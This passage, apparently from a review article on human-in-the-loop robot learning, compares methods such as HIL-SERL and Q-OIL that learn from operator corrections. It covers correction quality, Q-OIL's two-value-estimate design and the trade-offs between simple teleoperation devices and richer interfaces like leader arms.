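With HIL-SERL, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task after one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks and six hours on one. The tasks included inserting memory cards, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and threading a belt around pulleys. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%. For most tasks, these used HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

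The robot still needed corrections for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, reinforcement learning reached 48% success on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, which is too fast to correct easily. The researchers also considered live corrections impractical for knocking a block out of a tower with a whip, another fast task, so they used only demonstrations.

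Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators not to repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task, because the software then overestimates how well the robot is doing and training can become unstable. They found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### Treating corrections as suggestions

*Q-OIL* starts from evidence that corrections are often poor. According to a reference estimate, the actions people took during corrections would need 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of corrections left the robot further from success than when the operator took over. People also often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left when the final policy grasped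 it from the right.

The method gives the agent a small bonus for actions the operator took, which encourages it to explore nearby. If the agent used a single value estimate, the bonus would spread backwards to the mistake that made the operator step in, and the agent would learn to value getting stuck. Peng and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded their agent for being under human control.

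*Q-OIL* prevents this with two estimates. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns only from the task's own reward. The other is

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) = r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus and is zero unless the operator was in control, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The policy learns from $Q_{\text{opt}}$. Because the value of the next step comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, the bonus never reaches the step before the intervention. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the bonus also applies to a smaller share of the data. RLIF also learns from the timing of interventions, but it penalises the step before one and gives no bonus for the correction.

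On two-armed tasks, *Q-OIL* succeeded more often than a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections. *Q-OIL* put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while the other method never did. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten trials, compared with 30% for the other method. With *Q-OIL*, the operator was also in control for less of the training, at 18% instead of 25% on the bottle task and 11% instead of 24% on the bean task.

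HIL-SERL's learning method failed to learn within the same short practice time in *Q-OIL*'s tests with real people on simulated robots. Its perfect scores elsewhere took longer training, so the results are consistent, but they show that the method can need a lot of practice.

### What four controls give up

In its study of how people intervene, *Q-OIL* limited operators to four controls, three for position and one for opening and closing the gripper, although the 3D mouse could have controlled six dimensions plus the gripper. The limit was meant to make it easier for people to correct the robot promptly and consistently. *Q-OIL* also removed rotation from the experiments with a real single arm, where the policy could not turn the gripper either.

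An interface that lets the operator move the gripper but not rotate it prevents rotation errors, but it also makes some corrections impossible. For example, an operator who sees the robot approaching a pen at the wrong angle can't correct the angle. If the policy can still rotate the gripper, recording zeros for rotation during corrections would teach it not to rotate. Training methods such as CLIC can avoid this by leaving uncorrected dimensions unconstrained. If the policy can't rotate the gripper either, the data is consistent, but the robot can't learn tasks that require rotation, such as pouring.

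For the backpack and coffee tasks, the researchers used leader arms that followed the robot and let the operator control every joint. They therefore chose the simple interface for simple tasks, and they didn't test whether four controls produced earlier or better corrections than six.

### Better interfaces or stronger learning

HIL-SERL is the best evidence that an ordinary device can be enough if the learning method is strong. But its 3D mouse could control all six dimensions of the robot hand's movement, and its grippers only opened, closed or stayed still. The robot also needed a reliable test of success, hours of practice and tasks where failure did little damage. With a many-fingered hand, the same mouse would leave most finger movements to trial and error. Zhu and colleagues' robot, whose actions each consisted of 54 numbers, needed data from people wearing gloves before reinforcement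 learning could help much.

A richer interface can supply coordinated movements that the robot would take a long time to find alone. It can also introduce faults, as the first version of Tian and colleagues' exoskeleton did, and it usually costs more. Yan and colleagues' leader arm costs about $1,000, which may be cheap compared with hours of robot time but is much more than a keyboard costs.

A stronger learning method probably helps most when corrections are poor. *Q-OIL* varied the quality of the corrections in simulated tests. With a perfect expert, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. With a weaker expert, *Q-OIL* was ahead. This suggests that a better learning method can partly make up for a bad interface, although a simulated expert with a lower success rate isn't the same as a person struggling with a joystick.

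Few studies vary both the interface and how the policy learns. Tian and colleagues come closest, but they varied the policy's touch information and trained every policy by imitation. Mandlekar and colleagues compared learning methods on the same data, all collected with a smartphone, while Yan and colleagues compared devices with one learning method. A more direct test would be to collect corrections with both a keyboard and a leader arm, then train policies on each set by imitation and by reinforcement learning. If the 20-point gap on the peg task disappeared with reinforcement learning, the keyboard would be good enough for that task.
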